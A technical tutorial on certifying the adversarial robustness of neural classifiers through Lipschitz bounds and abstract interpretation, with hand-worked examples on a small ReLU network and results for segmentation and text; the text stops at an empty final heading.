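# Bounding how input perturbations pass through non-expansive functions, and certifying the robustness of learned models

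## Perturbations, norms and functions that do not enlarge distances

A function is non-expansive if it never moves two points further apart. Rotations and reflections of the plane have this property, and so does casting a shadow straight down onto the floor. The property matters in machine learning because it limits how much a perturbation of the input can change the output. If every stage of a computation is non-expansive, a perturbation of size 0.1 at the input changes the output by at most 0.1, so a classifier whose leading score is far enough ahead of the others must keep its prediction. Research on certified robustness uses this reasoning to prove that particular models are robust at particular inputs. Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, produces the same kind of proof by computing with whole sets of inputs at once.

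Such proofs are in demand because of adversarial examples, which two groups discovered independently, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimization problem to find a perturbation to add to the input. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input that a person cannot tell from an ordinary one but that the model gets wrong. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) writes it as a point x + δ with δ small and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). Random noise of the same size seldom has this effect, because the effect depends on the direction of δ. An attacker can find a harmful direction with little computation.

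A model can withstand every attack tried on it and still fail on the next one. The best-known defense, adversarial training, searches for a damaging perturbation of each training example and fits the model to the perturbed version. But the search is approximate, so it may miss the worst perturbation. Other defenses have withstood the known attacks until somebody built or tuned a stronger one. A proof of robustness rules out any successful attack for the inputs and perturbation sizes it covers.

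### What a proof of robustness claims

A classifier f rests on a score function F, which assigns a number to each class; the prediction f(x) is the class with the highest score. Write δ = x′ − x for the perturbation that leads from an input x to a changed version x′, and ‖δ‖ for its size under some norm. Then f is robust at x for radius ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

This claim covers infinitely many points, so no finite number of tests can establish it. A certificate, or certified radius, is a value of ε for which the claim has been proved.

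Robustness and certifiability are separate properties, as two examples from Brau and colleagues show. A network trained on heavily augmented data may be hard to fool even though nobody has a way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because the distance from an input to the decision boundary has a closed-form expression, but the certified radii are tiny if the data lie close to the boundary.

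A certificate also does not show whether the prediction is right. If a model mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign and that prediction is certified, the model makes the same mistake on every nearby image. Certifying correctness would require the true label at prediction time, which no current method has. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which they can certify a stated ε. This is a lower bound on the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and robustly at that ε, because a proof can fail even where no adversarial example exists.

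A verifier is a program that takes f, x and ε and tries to prove the statement above. It is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. It is complete if it always returns either a proof that the model is robust or a counterexample x′. Katz and colleagues proved that for networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity (defined just below) the verification problem is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Most verifiers for large networks are therefore incomplete, and return "unknown" when they fail to find a proof.

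### A network small enough to follow by hand

A neural network alternates linear maps, which multiply a vector by a matrix of learned weights, with simple nonlinear functions. The most common of these is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which acts on each component of a vector separately. Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden values and two classes:

h = ReLU(W1 x), y = W2 h,

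W1 = [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]], W2 = [[0.6, 0.8], [0.8, −0.6]].

Each inner bracket is one row of the matrix. At x = (2, 1), the first row of W1 gives 0.6·2 − 0.8·1 = 0.4 and the second gives 0.8·2 + 0.6·1 = 2.2. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU does not change them and h = (0.4, 2.2). The scores are then y1 = 0.6·0.4 + 0.8·2.2 = 2 and y2 = 0.8·0.4 − 0.6·2.2 = −1. The network predicts class 1 with a margin, the highest score minus the second highest, of 3.

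### Measuring a perturbation

Researchers in this field mainly use two norms. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the components, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i|. If x moves from (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.9), the perturbation is δ = (0.1, −0.1), with ℓ2 norm about 0.141 and ℓ∞ norm 0.1.

The choice of norm determines how an attacker may change an image. An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets every pixel change by up to ε. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly. The two norms satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞, but the factor √d is large in practice. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3072 components, so converting an ℓ2 certificate to an ℓ∞ certificate with this bound divides its radius by √d, or about 55.

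### Lipschitz constants and matrix norms

A number L is a Lipschitz constant of F if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′.

Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, reserve the name "Lipschitz constant" for the smallest L that satisfies the inequality and call anything larger an upper bound, while other writers accept any L that satisfies it. Any valid L will do for a certificate, though a larger one gives a smaller certified radius. F is non-expansive, or 1-Lipschitz, if L = 1 is valid, and a contraction if some L strictly below 1 is. The definition applies to the scores F, not to the predicted class, which jumps at the decision boundary and so has no Lipschitz constant unless it is the same everywhere. The margin links the two, because when the scores can change only slowly, closing a gap of 3 takes a perturbation of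 some minimum size.

For a linear layer F(x) = Wx + b, the bias b cancels in the difference F(x′) − F(x) = Wδ, so the smallest Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. In ℓ2 this factor is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of W. In ℓ∞ it is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W. This is because component i of Wδ is at most Σ_j |w_ij| · ‖δ‖∞ in absolute value, and a δ with entries of equal magnitude and signs matching those of row i reaches this bound.

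The absolute values in each row of both matrices sum to 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The perturbation δ = (0.1, −0.1) has the same signs as the first row of W1, and W1δ = (0.14, 0.02), whose ℓ∞ norm is 1.4 times that of δ. The ℓ2 norm remains 0.141. Whether a layer enlarges distances therefore depends on the norm, so the norm must be specified whenever a function is called non-expansive.

### Why constants multiply

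Suppose F has Lipschitz constant L_F and G has L_G, with the same norm on the space between them. Then

‖G(F(x′)) − G(F(x))‖ ≤ L_G · ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L_G · L_F · ‖x′ − x‖.

The first step applies the definition to G at the points F(x) and F(x′), and the second applies it to F. So L_G · L_F is a Lipschitz constant of the composition, and the same argument extends to any number of layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the rule in this form for every ℓp norm. Its most useful consequence is that a stack of non-expansive layers of any depth is non-expansive.

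The rule gives an upper bound, which is often loose. It is exact only if F maps the difference it stretches most to the direction that G stretches most, which need not happen. For a sum of two functions, the bound is the sum of their constants, so a residual network layer of the form x + φ(x) has the bound 1 + L_φ. If φ is non-expansive, this guarantees only a bound of 2 per layer, whereas composing non-expansive functions keeps the bound at 1.

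### Layers that do not enlarge distances

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. Then ‖Wδ‖₂² = δᵀWᵀWδ = δᵀδ = ‖δ‖₂², so W preserves every ℓ2 distance.

ReLU does not enlarge the distance between two numbers a and b, since |max(0, a) − max(0, b)| ≤ |a − b|. If both are positive, the two sides are equal. If neither is positive, the left side is zero. If only one is positive, the left side equals that number, which is at most its distance from the other because the other is zero or negative. Squaring and adding over the components gives the ℓ2 statement for vectors. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) contains the general lemma that a function acting on each component separately with Lipschitz constant ρ has Lipschitz constant ρ in every ℓp norm.

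Some networks use sorting as their nonlinearity, applied either to all the components of a vector or within small groups of them. Anil and colleagues introduced this function under the name GroupSort. As long as the order of the components stays the same, sorting just permutes them, which changes no norm. The straight segment between any two vectors a and b crosses finitely many regions in which the order is fixed, and sorting preserves the length of the piece in each. Sorting therefore maps the segment to a connected path of length ‖b − a‖, so the sorted versions of a and b are at most that far apart. Avant and Morgansen prove more generally that the smallest Lipschitz constant of a continuous function made of linear pieces is the largest norm among the matrices of its pieces.

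A max-pooling layer replaces each window of its input, such as a small patch of an image, with the largest value in the window. For two inputs a and b, if the largest entry of a in some window is at position j, then max a − max b ≤ a_j − b_j over that window. The same argument works with a and b exchanged, so each output changes by no more than some input in its window does. Squaring these changes and summing over the windows shows that the layer is non-expansive in ℓ2 if no two windows overlap, because each input then counts at most once.

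Max-pooling with overlapping windows can enlarge ℓ2 distances. For example, with three inputs and windows {1, 2} and {2, 3}, changing the input from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) moves it by 1 but moves the output from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a distance of √2. If an input can belong to as many as m windows, the smallest Lipschitz constant is √m, and Avant and Morgansen remark that researchers sometimes overlook this. Windows of 3 by 3 pixels that advance two pixels at a time put some pixels in four windows, so the constant is 2.

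| Layer | Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 | Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map Wx + b | spectral norm of W | largest absolute row sum of W |
| Orthogonal n × n matrix | 1 | between 1 and √n |
| ReLU | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 1 | 1 |
| Max-pooling, separate windows | 1 | 1 |
| Max-pooling, up to m windows per input | √m | 1 |

Some popular layers enlarge distances. Luo and colleagues recomputed the Lipschitz constants of common nonlinearities and corrected some published values. The sigmoid has constant 1/4 and softmax 1/2, where earlier papers gave 1 for both. The constant is about 1.13 for GELU and about 1.1 for Swish, so these two enlarge some distances slightly. Dot-product attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input.

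In the small network, W1 and W2 each have perpendicular columns of length 1, so both matrices are orthogonal. With ReLU between them, the composition rule makes the whole network non-expansive in ℓ2. For example, the inputs x = (2, 1) and x′ = (0, 1) are 2 apart. At x′, the first layer gives (−0.8, 0.6), ReLU turns this into (0, 0.6), and the scores are (0.48, −0.36). The score vectors for x and x′ are about 1.65 apart. The reduction of about 0.35 happens entirely at the ReLU, because the orthogonal matrices preserve distances.

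In ℓ∞ the composition rule gives a bound of 1.4 · 1 · 1.4 = 1.96, which is far too large near x. Both hidden values are positive there, so the network computes W2W1x, where W2W1 = [[1, 0], [0, −1]] only flips the sign of the second input. The first layer stretches the perturbation (0.1, −0.1) to ℓ∞ size 0.14, and the second layer turns it into (0.1, 0.1), which has size 0.1.

### Abstract interpretation: computing with sets

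A Lipschitz argument tracks only the size of the perturbation through the network, whereas abstract interpretation tracks a description of all the values that can occur. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 to analyze computer programs, and a neural network is a simple program, usually without loops.

Let X be a set of inputs, such as all points within ε of x. The exact set of resulting scores would settle whether the model is robust, but computing it is as hard as complete verification. The analyst therefore picks an abstract domain, which is a collection of simple descriptions of sets. The easiest to use are intervals, which give each component a lower and an upper bound and together form a box. An abstraction map α takes a set to a description that covers it, and a concretization map γ takes a description back to the set of all values it admits. *Safety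 and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two points, (0, 1) and (3, −9). Their interval description is [0, 3] for the first component and [−9, 1] for the second. Applying γ to this description gives a full rectangle, which includes points such as (1, 0) that were not in the original set. These extra points only make the analysis less precise, but the proof would be invalid if the description left out any point of the original set.

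Next, every function f in the network needs an abstract version f♯ that works on descriptions. It is sound if f♯ never loses a value, that is, if

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)) for every description a.

For ReLU on an interval [l, u], the interval [max(0, l), max(0, u)] is a sound bound on the output, so [−9, 1] becomes [0, 1]. Because a composition of sound steps is also sound, running the abstract versions of all layers in order gives an abstract network N♯ with N(X) ⊆ γ(N♯(α(X))). *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes one such tool, bases its claim to correctness on this inclusion.

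The last step is to check whether the predicted class has the highest score at every point the final description includes. If it does, the model is robust on all of X. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) stresses that a failed check is inconclusive. The point where it fails may be a real adversarial example or one of the extra points that the description includes.

How good can f♯ be? The classical answer uses an order on descriptions, in which a ⊑ b means that a is at least as precise as b. The maps α and γ form a Galois connection if both are monotone and

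α(S) ⊑ a exactly when S ⊆ γ(a).

The condition makes α(S) the most precise description that covers S, which for intervals is the tightest box. Given a Galois connection, any f also has a most precise sound version, usually called the best correct approximation. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026), in *Elusive but Coverable*, write it as f^A = α ∘ f ∘ γ. It applies f exactly to everything the description admits, then describes the result as tightly as the domain allows. No sound f♯ can be more precise, because soundness requires γ(f♯(a)) to contain f(γ(a)), and by the Galois condition every description that covers f(γ(a)) is at least as wide as α(f(γ(a))).

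Work on neural networks often uses domains in which some sets have no best description. For example, a disc has no smallest enclosing polygon, because one can always trim another corner. Singh and colleagues therefore require only that α map each set to a description that covers it. This is enough for soundness, even without a Galois connection.

Even the best approximations lose precision when one follows another. For example, suppose the input box contains all points within ℓ∞ distance ε of x = (2, 1), with ε small enough that both hidden values stay positive. The network only flips a sign there, so the true set of scores is also a box of half-width ε. But W1 turns the input box into a tilted square, and the tightest upright box around that square has half-width 1.4ε. Applying W2 to this larger box and again taking the tightest upright box gives a half-width of 1.96ε, nearly twice the true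 value. The ℓ∞ composition rule overestimates by the same factor because both methods discard information about which directions the first layer produced.

An abstraction is complete for f when no such loss occurs, that is, when α ∘ f = f♯ ∘ α. Describing the input and then computing gives the same result as computing exactly and then describing the output. Intervals are complete for ReLU on a single number because ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so it maps the endpoints of the tightest interval to the endpoints of the new one. They are not complete for the first row of W1. The expression 0.6x1 − 0.8x2 is zero at both (0, 0) and (4, 3), so the exact answer is the interval [0, 0], but the box around the two points gives [−2.4, 2.4]. Carpenter and Giacobazzi use a weaker, local version that requires equality only at chosen input sets, which suits certificates because each certificate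 concerns one set. An ℓ∞ ball is already a box, so the first linear layer is locally complete there, and the loss of precision starts at the second.

Singh and colleagues use the word for a different condition, that f♯ reproduce the image of every description exactly, f(γ(a)) = γ(f♯(a)). The two conditions are not equivalent. The absolute value maps every interval exactly onto an interval, but the set {−1, 1} has the image {1}, while the smallest interval containing it, [−1, 1], has the image [0, 1].

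An abstraction's completeness concerns its precision, while a verifier is complete if it always reaches a verdict. A complete abstraction only partly helps a verifier do so. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025) states that an analysis with a complete abstraction raises no false alarms, provided the domain can express the property in question. Robustness is a comparison between two scores, which separate intervals for y1 and y2 cannot express. If the possible scores are (1, 0) and (3, 2), class 1 leads by 1 in both cases, but the tightest box around them also contains (1, 2), where class 2 wins. A verifier that uses only the box must therefore return "unknown".

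## From a sensitivity bound to a certified radius

Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant of the scores gives a certified radius, up to a small factor. The factor is needed because a perturbation can lower the leading score and raise a competing one at the same time.

### The theorem and its proof

Let the score function F have Lipschitz constant L, with the ℓp norm on both the inputs and the scores. Let y be the predicted class at x, and M the margin there. Define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1, so q = 2 for the ℓ2 norm and q = 1 for the ℓ∞ norm. Then x + δ has the same prediction as x whenever

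‖δ‖_p < M / (L · 2^(1/q)).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this for ℓ2 in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) proved it for every ℓp norm in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*.

To see why it holds, write Δ = F(x + δ) − F(x) for the change in the scores, so that ‖Δ‖_p ≤ L · ‖δ‖_p. Class y leads any other class j by at least M at x, and the perturbation reduces this lead by Δ_j − Δ_y. Only two components of Δ matter here, and

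Δ_j − Δ_y ≤ |Δ_j| + |Δ_y| ≤ 2^(1/q) · ‖(Δ_j, Δ_y)‖_p ≤ 2^(1/q) · L · ‖δ‖_p.

The middle step applies Hölder's inequality to (|Δ_j|, |Δ_y|) and the vector (1, 1), whose ℓq norm is 2^(1/q). If ‖δ‖_p is below the stated radius, the right-hand side is below M and the score of y still exceeds that of j. This holds for every j, so the prediction cannot change. At exactly the stated radius two scores may tie, so the certificate covers only perturbations of smaller norm.

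The factor comes from the smallest change in the scores that closes a gap of M, which is to lower the top score by M/2 and raise its rival by M/2. In ℓ2 this change has length √(M²/4 + M²/4) = M/√2, so the factor is √2. Moving one score alone would require a change of length M. In ℓ∞ the length is the larger of the two changes, M/2, so the factor is 2. In ℓ1 the length is the sum of the two changes, which is M however they are divided, so the factor is 1.

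A large margin does not ensure robustness unless L is small. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56, a common image network, had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz classifier had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the theorem corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

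### The radius of the small network

The small network has margin 3 at x = (2, 1). It is non-expansive in ℓ2, so L = 1 and the certified radius is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12.

No larger radius is possible. The perturbation δ = (−1.5, −1.5) has length 1.5 · √2 = 3/√2 and moves the input to (0.5, −0.5), where the hidden values are 0.7 and 0.1 and both scores equal 0.5. Slightly further along the same line, at (0.45, −0.55), the scores are 0.45 and 0.55, so the model predicts class 2.

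The ℓ∞ certificate is looser. The composition rule gave L = 1.96, so the certified radius is 3/(2 · 1.96) ≈ 0.77, but the nearest tie is again (0.5, −0.5), at an ℓ∞ distance of 1.5, almost twice as far.

### A separate constant for each pair of classes

The theorem bounds the whole score vector, although a prediction depends only on differences between scores. Let L_yj be a Lipschitz constant of the single function F_y − F_j, with the chosen norm on the inputs. The model is robust at x for radius ε if

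F_y(x) − F_j(x) > L_yj · ε for every class j other than y,

because no perturbation of size ε can reduce the lead over j by more than L_yj · ε. The factor 2^(1/q) no longer appears. By the proof above, 2^(1/q) · L is always a valid choice for L_yj, so the pairwise test is never weaker if one uses the smallest constants.

The certified radius is now the smallest of the ratios (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / L_yj, and the runner-up class does not always determine it. If y leads one class by 3 with L_yj = 1 and another by 4 with L_yj = 2, the ratios are 3 and 2, so the lower-scoring class determines the radius of 2.

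Tsuzuku and colleagues obtain pairwise constants from the last layer with little computation. If w_i is the row of weights that produces score i, and the layers before it have constant L_sub in ℓ2, then L_sub · ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ is a valid L_yj. When the rows are orthogonal and have length 1, their difference has length √2, and these constants do not increase the certified radius. If a model has two classes and its rows have length 1 and meet at 60 degrees, the difference has length 1, and the certified radius is √3 ≈ 1.73 times what the theorem gives with the spectral norm of that layer.

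Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, describe a pairwise version and a simpler one that bounds each score separately. If score i has constant K_i, the lead of y over j shrinks at a rate of at most K_y + K_j. This bound assumes that one perturbation can lower score y and raise score j, each at its maximum rate, which is often impossible.

The small network has so few linear pieces that we can find the exact Lipschitz constant of y1 − y2 by hand. Where both hidden values are positive, y1 − y2 = x1 + x2, which an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change by at most 2ε. The difference changes more slowly on every other piece, so the constant is 2. This gives a radius of 3/2, which is exact.

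| Bound on how fast the lead can shrink | ℓ2 radius at (2, 1) | ℓ∞ radius at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the constants of the two scores | 1.50 | 0.77 |
| The theorem, with L from the composition rule | 2.12 | 0.77 |
| Difference of last-layer rows | 2.12 | 1.34 |
| Exact constant of y1 − y2 | 2.12 | 1.50 |
| True distance to the nearest tie | 2.12 | 1.50 |

For a linear classifier, the pairwise test is always exact. *Enhancing Robustness of Neural Networks through Fourier Stabilization* (2021) uses the underlying formula, in which the ℓp distance from x to a linear decision boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the ℓq norm of the weights. The ℓ2 certificate at (2, 1) is also exact because the network is linear all the way from that point to the nearest tie.

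### Why the radius usually falls short

The certified radius is looser at other inputs to the same network. At (0, −2) the hidden values are 1.6 and 0, the scores are 0.96 and 1.28, and the network predicts class 2 with margin 0.32. The certified ℓ2 radius is 0.32/√2 ≈ 0.23, but the nearest tie is at (1, −1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 away. The radius is more than six times too small, even though the constant is the smallest possible for the whole network.

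The reason is that ReLU has set the second hidden value to zero. Around (0, −2), the difference between the scores changes at a rate of at most 0.2, while the certificate allows for rates up to √2, which the network reaches only elsewhere. A local Lipschitz constant, which covers only inputs near x, would certify a larger radius of 1.2, because the second hidden value stays at zero within that distance. Extending the radius to 1.41 would require more information about the function than its steepest slope.

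Tsuzuku and colleagues measured these losses on an image classifier with ordinary training. They estimated that the computed constant was 39.9 times the true global one, and that using local constants would have increased the certified radius by a further factor of 1.13. The smallest adversarial perturbation that an attack found was another 1.82 times larger. The factors are approximate because they estimated the true constants from the steepest gradients they could find. Together, these factors make the certified radius about 80 times smaller than that perturbation, mostly because of how L was computed.

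### Classifiers whose score is the distance

With two classes, let s(x) be the ℓ2 distance from x to the decision boundary, with a plus sign where the classifier predicts class 1 and a minus sign where it predicts class 2. Using this signed distance function as the score would give a certified radius equal to the true distance to the boundary. *The Signed Distance Function* proposed learning s instead of a label of +1 or −1.

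*The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that the signed distance function s is 1-Lipschitz by considering two cases. If x and x′ lie on the same side of the boundary, a path from x to the boundary can go through x′ and then to the boundary point nearest x′. The distance at x is therefore at most the distance at x′ plus ‖x − x′‖₂, and the same holds with the points exchanged. If x and x′ lie on opposite sides, the segment between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary sum to at most ‖x − x′‖₂. Since s is a single score with Lipschitz constant 1, its certified radius at x is |s(x)|, which is the true distance to the boundary.

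Every two-class classifier has a signed distance function that makes the same predictions away from the boundary. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) concludes that exact certificates need not reduce accuracy, because the signed distance function of the best possible classifier has the same error rate as that classifier, and no classifier with the same predictions has larger valid certificates.

It is difficult to build a network that computes the signed distance. The gradient of a signed distance function has ℓ2 length exactly 1 almost everywhere, but the gradient of a 1-Lipschitz score is only guaranteed to have length at most 1. Wherever the gradient is shorter, the score grows more slowly than the distance and the certificate is too small. In the small network, (y1 − y2)/√2 has a gradient of length 1 around (2, 1) but only 0.14 around (0, −2). Brau and colleagues show that a smooth score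 whose gradient has length 1 on an open set containing the boundary equals the signed distance near the boundary.

*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) describes how to learn the signed distance function from examples of normal data alone. The method generates artificial points that fill the rest of the input space, leaving a gap around the data, and trains a 1-Lipschitz network to separate these points from the normal examples. In theory, minimizing the loss yields the signed distance function, but a finite network trained on samples only approximates it.

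Leino and colleagues use signed distances to prove that a global constant can certify any finite set of points that local constants can. If a classifier is robust at radius ε at every point in the set, two points with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their ε-balls would share a point with two predictions. A new classifier can give each input the original prediction at the nearest point in the set, and use the signed distance to the resulting boundary as its score. Each point in the set is more than ε from that boundary, so a global constant of 1 certifies them all. The new classifier may behave quite differently from the original on unseen inputs, and Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find such a function.

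### What the guarantee covers

The certificate covers every perturbation in the ball and takes little compute. L is computed only once, after training, and each new input then needs a single forward pass to get the scores needed to compute the radius.

Leino and colleagues build the check into the model by adding a "not certified" output. The model returns it whenever a perturbation of size at most ε could raise another class's score to match the top one. If two inputs are at most ε apart and the model certifies both at radius ε/2, they must have the same prediction, because the midpoint between them lies within both certified balls. The model always returns "not certified" for inputs near a decision boundary.

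A certified prediction can still be wrong. The guarantee also does not cover perturbations larger than the radius. The prediction may change just beyond it or stay the same for much larger perturbations. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, while real programs round. The norm may also be a poor measure of what matters. For example, a 32 by 32 color image has 3072 values, each from 0 to 1. Hardly anyone would notice if every value rose by 2/255, but this perturbation has ℓ2 norm 0.43 and lies outside a certified radius of 0.24. Shifting a detailed image sideways by one pixel can produce a far larger perturbation.

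### The same argument with random noise

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with a certificate. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and predicts the class that wins most often. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the two most frequent classes, and let Ψ⁻¹(p) be the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Brau and colleagues point out that Ψ⁻¹(p_A), as a function of the input, has ℓ2 Lipschitz constant 1/σ whatever the original classifier was. Adding the constants of two scores gives 2/σ, and the certified radius is

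(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen and colleagues had proposed this radius for smoothing. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it is about 0.64. In practice one must estimate the probabilities by sampling, so smoothing needs many forward passes and its certificate has a small probability of being wrong.

### Certifying a label for every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel of an image a class, such as "road" or "person". The theorem gives each pixel its own radius r_i, computed from the margin at that pixel. Counting the pixels with r_i ≤ ε would be too pessimistic, because an attacker cannot use the full budget ε on each pixel separately.

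*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) bounds the number of pixel labels that a single perturbation can change. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, an input perturbation of ℓ2 size ε changes the whole output by at most Lε. Changing the label of pixel i, which has certified radius r_i, requires a change of at least L · r_i in that pixel's scores. Since different pixels have separate scores, the squares of these changes add, so an attacker can flip a set of pixels only if the sum of their r_i² is at most ε². The bound is found by sorting the pixels by radius and counting how many squared radii can be added, smallest first, before the total exceeds ε². With radii 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and ε = 0.3, the first two squares sum to 0.05, and the third brings the total to 0.14, which is above 0.09. At most two labels can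 therefore change, although three pixels have a radius of 0.3 or less.

On 1024 × 1024 pixel street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, this method certified that at least 81.8% of pixels keep a correct label at ε = 0.1, taking about 0.1 seconds per image. Randomized smoothing on an unconstrained network reached 83.1%, but needed 80 forward passes and about a minute per image. At ε = 0.17, this method certified 77.3% of pixels and randomized smoothing certified 84.8%.

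These budgets are tiny for images of this size. With values from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, ε = 0.1 lets an attacker change about 650 of the 3.1 million values by one step each. The average over all pixels also hides weaker guarantees for individual classes. Massena and colleagues computed a guarantee for the "person" class alone, measured as the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area. It fell from 47.4% without a perturbation to 3.8% at ε = 0.1, because people fill few pixels and the bound lets the attacker concentrate the whole perturbation on them. On a dataset for detecting polyps in endoscopy images, the guarantee at ε = 0.1 allowed the network to miss 61% of polyp pixels.

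Real attacks may do much less damage than the bound allows, since it covers every output change up to size Lε, including many that no change to the image can produce. Massena and colleagues found that the gap between the certificates and the best attacks they tried widened as ε grew.

### Certifying text under edits

The proof requires a distance between inputs, but the distance doesn't have to come from a norm. For text, a natural choice is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. If the lead of class y over class j changes by at most G_yj per edit, then dividing the lead by G_yj and rounding down gives a number of edits that cannot make j overtake y. The certified radius is the smallest of these values over all classes j other than y.

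*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) computes Lipschitz constants for convolutional text classifiers. Inside the network a text is a sequence of vectors, for which the Levenshtein distance is not defined, so the paper uses the ERP distance. This is the smallest total over all ways of turning one sequence into another, where deleting or inserting a vector adds its norm and replacing it adds the norm of the difference. For the input characters, coded as one-hot vectors, the ERP distance with the ℓ∞ norm equals the Levenshtein distance.

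Each layer then gets a constant. The first layer maps each character to a learned vector. One edit inserts, deletes or replaces one vector, so this layer's constant is the largest norm of any such vector or of the difference between any two. A convolution combines neighboring vectors using one weight matrix per position in its window, and its constant is the sum of the norms of those matrices. The network then adds up the resulting vectors and applies a final linear layer, whose constant depends on the difference between two rows of weights, as in the pairwise test above. G_yj is the product of these constants.

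Dividing each layer by its constant during training makes the classifier 1-Lipschitz. On AG-News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, the best such model classified 74.8% of texts correctly. Its certified robust accuracy was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two, and certification took about 0.01 seconds per text. For one edit, the researchers also checked the model on every possible variant, up to 85,686 for a single text. This took about 29 seconds per text and showed that the model was correct and robust on 62.1% of texts. The Lipschitz bound therefore failed to certify more than a third of these texts. For two edits, the exhaustive check was too slow to run.

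Results varied widely between datasets. On a fake-news dataset the method certified 75.3% of texts for two edits, close to the 79.3% that survived an attack. On short film reviews it certified at most 1.8%. Longer texts were easier to certify, and the researchers suggest this is because one character matters less to the meaning of a long text.

The method does not extend to the transformers behind large language models, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Most of these models also group characters into tokens first, so certifying them would also require a bound on how much a single edit can change that grouping.

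## Bounding the sensitivity of a network that is already trained

A network trained by someone else usually comes without a known Lipschitz constant. Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the smallest one exactly is NP-hard, so practical methods compute an upper bound instead. The fastest methods analyze each layer separately, while slower ones also account for how neighboring layers interact.

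Underestimating a network's Lipschitz constant can certify an input that is not robust, while overestimating it only shrinks the certified radius. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, consider underestimation the more serious error. Certificates therefore cannot use methods such as CLEVER, which estimates the constant from a sample of gradients and can underestimate it. Jordan and Dimakis found CLEVER inaccurate on parts of the input space even for small networks.

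### The product of layer norms

With non-expansive activations, the composition rule gives the cheapest ℓ2 bound, ‖W_m‖ · … · ‖W_1‖, where ‖W‖ stands for the spectral norm.

The product of the layers' spectral norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant because the output direction that one layer stretches most rarely lines up with the input direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, the absolute value can be written as the ReLU network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer is a column A with entries 1 and −1, and the second is the row B = (1, 1). Both have spectral norm √2, so their product is 2, although the absolute value has Lipschitz constant 1. The first layer sends every input change along the direction (1, −1), while the second layer stretches (1, 1) most and maps (1, −1) to zero.

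*Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2019) measured this misalignment on 1000 random networks with 8 inputs and layers of 10, 6 and 3 neurons. On average, the norm of W3W2W1 was 0.37 times the product of the norms of W1, W2 and W3.

The gap grows with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, computed a layer product of 3.07 × 10¹⁰ for a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, while the gradient norm at the input they studied was 0.0015. The network may be much steeper elsewhere, so this gap may overstate the product's error as a bound on the global Lipschitz constant. Even so, a certificate that uses the product at that input is weaker by the full gap.

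### Computing a spectral norm from the safe side

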